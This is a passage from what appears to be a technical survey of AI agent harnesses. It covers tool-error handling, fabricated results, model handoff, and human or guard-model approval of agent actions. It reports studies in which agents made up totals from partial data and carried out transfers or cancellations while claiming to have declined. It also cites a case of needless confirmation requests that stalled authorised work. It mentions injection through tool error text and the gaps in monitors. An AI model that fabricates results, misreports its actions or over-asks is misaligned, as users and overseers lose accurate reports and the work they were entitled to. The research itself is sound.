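The harness may matter more than model size. In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, agents built with LangChain kept more of their score when faults occurred than agents built with two other frameworks. This evidence is only suggestive because one of the two differences was not statistically significant, and in the other comparison the other framework's agents met almost four times as many faults as LangChain's. All the fault tests in this section used models from June 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

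### The same error in a different place

An error normally reaches the model as the result of a tool call. Woo and colleagues tested whether the same information works better elsewhere in the conversation, using open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary error stayed in the tool result, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers instead removed the failed call and described it in a note within the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly, both to temporary errors and to errors that named a value to change.

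Removing the failed call caused a serious problem for Llama models. After errors that retrying could not fix, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the error was in the tool result, but in only 2% when the researchers replaced the failed call with a note. The model stopped every time when they kept the failed call and added the note after it in a new user message. This arrangement worked best overall, though not for every model.

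The researchers built it into the software that runs the model. This raised success on ToolMaze's visible errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but made no measurable difference on another benchmark. The software guessed the type of each failure from the error's wording, and gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors. Software that was given the type of each failure scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it left its advice in the tool result. Tool developers can therefore help agents by labelling each error as temporary, fixable or permanent.

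The note is also risky because it copies the tool's error text into a user message, and an attacker who controls a tool could hide instructions in that text. A harness should write the note without copying the error text.

In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access, and the right response was to report this. The agent did so in all 12 runs with the note and in 7 of 12 without it. In the other 5, it wrote a file of results that it could only have made up.

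### When agents make up a result

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford studied such fabrication in 2,100 runs on 30 tasks, with real files, databases and a local web server. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one. The type of fault affected fabrication more than the choice of model did.

| Fault | Correct | Made up | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
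| Malformed data | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |

In one run with partial data, the agent received only half the rows but reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. The 38% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the reply contained nothing the fault could damage.

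To check that the content of a tool's reply was causing agents to make up answers, the researchers changed only what one call returned. Agents made up an answer in 35% of runs when the call returned partial data, 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16% when it returned a refusal.

Kaynar and colleagues also report that agents fabricated in 7% of runs when they retried a failing call three or more times, and in 21% when they retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying makes agents less likely to fabricate, because the retry count includes only calls that visibly failed. Runs with partial data therefore fall mostly into the low-retry group, whatever the agent did.

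Telling the agents to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. The instruction didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Letting a model reason before it acts seems to help, since fabrication rose to 25.6% when the researchers removed that step.

They then added a monitor, run by a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each step and can send the agent up to five corrections. Before the final answer goes out, it makes four checks:

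1. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. Otherwise, code searches the tool results for the main values in the answer, and objects if it finds none of them.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
4. A model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

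An objection sends the answer back for one revision but doesn't block it. The researchers relied on code because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was made up, had rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The monitor raised correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final checks. The monitor also needed many reviews, an average of 6.4 per run for agents that took about 11 steps. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up fewer answers but also gave fewer correct ones.

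With partial data, the monitor cut fabrication only from 38% to 32%. In most of these runs it never acted, because no error triggered it. The recalculation doesn't help either, because if the agent receives only half the rows, its sum still matches those rows.

This is better fixed in the tool. If a query returns "10 of 20 rows", the agent can see that rows are missing, and the harness can avoid labeling their sum a total. The newest models noticed such a gap when a search reported a count of two matching reservations.

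### Passing the work to another model

Sometimes the tools work but the model can't manage the task, and a stronger model could take over. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a question of when to stop. Suppose the small model has a probability *b* of finishing correctly and the stronger one has a probability *q*. A wrong answer costs *L*, handing over costs *γ*, and each of the *n* steps the small model has left costs *κ*. Handing over then has an expected cost of *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and carrying on costs *nκ* + (1 − *b*)*L*. Handing over is cheaper when

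*b* < *q* − *γ*/*L* + *nκ*/*L*.

With Shaikh's example values (*q* = 0.9, *L* = 1, *γ* = 0.15 and *κ* = 0.002), the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below 75% at the last step, or below about 83% with 39 steps left. Under this rule, a model that starts with a 60% chance hands over most tasks after the first step, before there is much evidence about how they are going.

A better rule considers what the agent might learn from another step that uses few resources. Shaikh calculates this rule backwards from the last step, and the threshold stays below 0.1 until the end, when it jumps to 0.75. In a simulation, the agent handed over 40% of tasks with this rule and accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 68% and 93.4% with the simpler rule.

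Both rules depend on a good estimate of *b*. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The system also handed over fewer tasks, because the small model seemed confident when it was wrong.

The only test on real models used 257 short programming tasks and a fixed threshold rather than the better rule. The small model solved 62% and the larger one 81%. Together they solved 75%, using about as many tokens as the small model alone. But the larger model is more than four times the size of the small one, so each of its tokens takes more computation, and the pair used more computation than the token count suggests.

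The larger model in that test started each task afresh. In practice, it often takes over a long conversation that already contains mistakes. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on coding tasks with two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers switched from the cheap model to the strong one at preset points. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each method closed, and the average cost per task.

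| Method | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Use the strong model from the start | 100%, $0.72 | 100%, $0.47 |
| Hand over the files and the full history | 47%, $1.61 | 36%, $0.36 |
| Hand over the files and a summary by the cheap model | 60%, $0.75 | 40%, $0.27 |
| Hand over only the edited files | 64%, $0.81 | 84%, $0.50 |
| Discard everything and restart with the strong model | 100%, $0.90 | 100%, $0.51 |

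Restarting with the strong model closes the whole gap by definition, because it produces that model's ordinary result, with the cost of the abandoned work added. For the Claude pair, restarting was both better and cheaper than continuing with the cheap model's full history, which seems to mislead the strong model.

The history helps in the opposite direction, when the strong model starts and the cheap one finishes. The full history preserved 50% of the quality gap for Claude and 79% for GPT, compared with 28% and 53% for the files alone.

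Restarting a coding task is easy because the harness can reset the files. A model that takes over a customer's case without the old conversation needs the harness's log of past actions, or it may repeat a refund, as a restored agent can.

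## When should a person decide, and what should they be shown?

A person should decide when the expected harm from the agent's mistake outweighs the time it takes to review the action. The person should see the exact action and what it will change, because the wording of a command often doesn't reveal its effect. But approval is a weak safeguard if the agent asks too often. In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

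### Approval, escalation and abstention

Approval covers a single action, while escalation hands a person a decision or a whole task. An agent can also abstain, meaning it declines to act, whether or not a person takes over.

Suppose the shop's agent may give customers up to €50 in credit. If it wants to give €60, it asks a manager to approve it and then carries on. If a customer reports that an order was placed with a stolen card, the agent should escalate the whole case. If a customer asks it to cancel an order that has already shipped, and the shop's rules forbid this, it should abstain and explain why. A manager can decide on the credit in seconds, but whoever takes over the stolen-card case has to understand it first.

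### The cost of a person's time

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a rule for escalation that matches the earlier one for asking the user, with a review in place of the question. The agent should hand over when

*p* × *E* > *R*,

where *p* is the chance of an error, *E* is its cost and *R* is the cost of a review. If a wrong refund costs the shop €200 and a review costs €5, the threshold is 5/200, or a 2.5% chance of error.

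An agent that misjudges *p* will apply the rule wrongly. If it is wrong 5% of the time, acting costs an average of 0.05 × €200 = €10, so it should pay €5 for a review. But if it estimates its error rate at only 1%, it calculates an expected cost of €2 and acts without a review, which costs the shop an average of €5 more than a review would. An agent that estimates 5% when the true rate is 1% makes the opposite mistake and spends €5 to avoid an expected loss of €2.

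DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. For each case, the model read a hint about how often a simple rule was right, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the case to a person. They estimated how accurate the rule had to be before each model handed over only half of its cases.

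| Model | Accuracy at which it hands over half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over most decisions even if the hint were always right. No threshold in the table is wrong, because the models weren't given the costs. But a company that replaces one model with another could suddenly send its staff far more decisions, or far fewer. Model size doesn't predict the direction of the change. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

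The researchers then told two models that an error cost four times as much as a review, which puts the correct threshold at 75% accuracy. This information alone barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which made the right choice 64% of the time instead of 62%. Letting it reason at length didn't help on its own, but the two together raised the figure to 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76% with the costs alone, and to 87% with the costs and more reasoning.

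Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation brought it to almost 100% correct, even on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on, but it still relied on the hint for its accuracy figure. Without the hint, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the fourfold cost it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to estimate its own chance of error, which an agent in real use would usually need to do because it seldom gets such a hint.

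### Agents that act and then decline

*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out one version of each task. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%.

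Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back in 65.4% of the others, while Opus acted correctly in 76.5% and held back in 79.0%. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at holding back. They were no more likely to hold back when the task would change something than when it only called for a report, which is a good reason not to let the model decide whether to act.

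In 115 runs (2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back), the agent went ahead and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of its runs on tasks that would change something. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, yet each posted a $500 transfer. In another, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A user who reads only the final message would think nothing had happened.

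When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already shown it to the agent. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, as they did with the two matching reservations. The tasks are machine-made, though each of the three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs judged at least 94% of them to be well designed.

Instructions in the prompt are an unreliable remedy. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. When they told GPT-4o to pause before risky actions, the share of authorised tasks it completed fell from 79% to 4%, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. They then moved the check into the harness, where code looked for missing details and a separate guard model judged whether the user had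 authorised the action. Across the seven models, this stopped 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous actions and let 75% to 92% of the authorised ones through. Only 24 of the tasks were authorised, so each one changes the second figure by about four points.

### Building an approval

A harness can make sure that a person's "yes" covers one action and nothing else:

1. **Pause.** The harness holds the tool call before it runs.
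2. **Save the state.** It stores the conversation, the pending call and the log of earlier calls.
3. **Show the action and its effect.** For a refund, the person sees the customer, the order, the amount, the account that will receive the money and whether the shop can get it back.
4. **Bind the permission.** The harness records the exact function and arguments, and the permission covers that call once. If the manager changes €60 to €40, the permission covers €40.
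5. **Set an expiry.** The permission lapses after a fixed time, or earlier if the facts behind it change, for example because the order has shipped.
6. **Resume.** The harness checks the expiry and the current record, then runs the stored call with an idempotency key. It doesn't ask the model to write the call again, since the model might write a different one.

When Codex's automatic reviewer blocks an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The approval doesn't cover similar actions later. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can block it again if company policy doesn't let users override that type of block.

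Many approval prompts let a user approve much more than the action at hand. Zhong and colleagues show an example from Codex, which a user had asked to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a one-line script with several commands and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can rewrite any file it can reach. A user who chose that option to finish the small edit would also have approved many edits not yet proposed.

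### Showing what a command will do

Uninformative prompts were a cause in 31 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files. Some prompts showed long commands that few people could follow, and others showed short commands that gave no indication of what they would do, such as `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code is in that file.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. In one project, however, it deletes the source code and the Git history because the project's build file defines "clean" differently.

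Caper runs a command before anyone approves it. It takes a snapshot of an isolated copy of the workspace, runs the command there without network access, and records which files the command reads and changes and where it tries to connect. It condenses this record into a report of a few kilobytes. In one case, the report showed that a script for checking software dependencies had read a file of passwords and then tried to contact outside servers. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

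Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% for the best of six existing systems. Caper also wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. The researchers built this benchmark themselves to contain the kind of hidden effect that Caper observes. On SABER, a benchmark by another team, the gap was smaller (6.7% against 14.8%).

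The approver in these tests was a model, so the tests don't show how well people would judge the same reports. Caper also can't try out a payment or an email, because the sandbox can't undo them. For such actions, the prompt has to rely on the tool call's arguments and what the developer knows about the tool.

### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic reported early in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The study with planted commands is better evidence of carelessness because the right answer was always to refuse. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

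The testers worked in an artificial project, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files. Also, Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval. But even if careful owners caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

This changes the calculation for escalation, which assumed that the reviewer is always right. If a review catches only 13.6% of errors, a €5 review of a possible €200 error is worth the money only when

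0.136 × *p* × 200 > 5,

or when the chance of error is above about 18%. Below that, the shop would be paying for reviews that prevent too little harm to cover their cost.

People who tire of prompts often turn them off, which helps to explain the 80 reports in which the agent could act without asking. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to allow shell commands. Most of those rules covered whole programming languages, so they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

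### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's response is the guard model described earlier, which blocked 89% of the commands in the tester study. Terminal sessions on every plan now start with it on, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The guard model did much worse in the 128-scenario stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately used requests with a clear aim but an unclear target, scope or level of risk.

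Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the guard. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

OpenAI gives a similar job to a second agent in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask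 the user.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic test actions that went beyond the user's wishes, and approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. It therefore rarely blocks actions that users would approve, but the 99.1% approval rate is poor evidence of good judgement, because users approve nearly everything. The reviewer doesn't receive actions that stay inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't catch an agent that deletes the wrong file in the user's own project.

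### Frequent prompts or one review at the end

Staging, described earlier, replaces many prompts with one review at the end. In YoloFS, that review shows only the net changes, so a temporary file that the agent created and later deleted doesn't appear. Users can also leave the changes staged until they have time to review them properly. They make fewer decisions than they would with a prompt for every command, and have better information for each one.

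A review at the end has drawbacks too. If the agent misunderstood the task at the start, it may have spent an hour on useless changes. The reviewer may also approve a list of 2,000 changed files as reflexively as they would the fiftieth prompt. And it is too late by then to stop the agent from reading a secret or sending an email.

Having users approve a plan at the start can prevent some of the wasted work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. They may reject them because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

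The evidence favours staging ordinary file changes and prompting individually only for actions that reveal data, spend money or affect other people. People are much more likely to give a considered answer to an agent that asks three times a day than to one that asks 300 times.

### What a handover should contain

A person who takes over a task needs to know what the agent has already changed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that a handover cover what the agent attempted, which condition it couldn't meet and what the person has to decide. For a refund that timed out, it could look like this:

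| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Cancel my order and refund me", in the customer's own words |
| Work done | The agent confirmed the customer's identity and cancelled the order |
| Reason for stopping | The refund request timed out, and the payment company can't yet confirm its status |
| Current state | The order is cancelled. The refund of €149 may or may not have gone through |
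| Decision needed | Whether to wait, or to contact the payment company. Nobody should send a new refund under a different key |
| Saved context | The conversation, the log of tool calls and the idempotency key |

The harness should use its log to show the person what work has been completed and what the current state is. Agents often report success after a duplicate payment, and some claim to have declined an action that they carried out, so a summary by the model could mislead the person making the decision. The model can still explain the customer's problem in a sentence or two.

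*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), would make such records portable between products. In its example, an agent proposes a credit above its limit, and a reviewer changes the amount and records the reason as goodwill. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to agree before the shop pays. CHAP stores the edit, the reason and the signed approval. Years later, an auditor can use them to reconstruct the case and confirm who approved the payment, but not whether that person read the request carefully.

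### When nobody answers

A request that expires without an answer should never count as approved. The harness should leave the action undone and record that nobody answered. CHAP keeps an agent's decision to abstain separate from a timeout because the two call for different responses. Similarly, when Codex's automatic reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, so the agent has no reason to abandon a sound plan.

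If the first person doesn't answer within a set time, the harness can send the request to a second person. If the first person replies "yes" after the request expires, the harness should check the current facts and ask again, because the order may have shipped overnight.

Waiting for a reply can also do harm. If a hotel booking can be cancelled for free only until midnight, an agent that waits until morning has in effect decided to keep the room. The agent should state the deadline in its request and say what will happen if nobody replies. Better still, it can ask at the start of the task what to do if it gets no reply. An instruction such as "cancel the room if you haven't heard from me by ten" permits one exact action, and the person gives it while they are still available to think about it.
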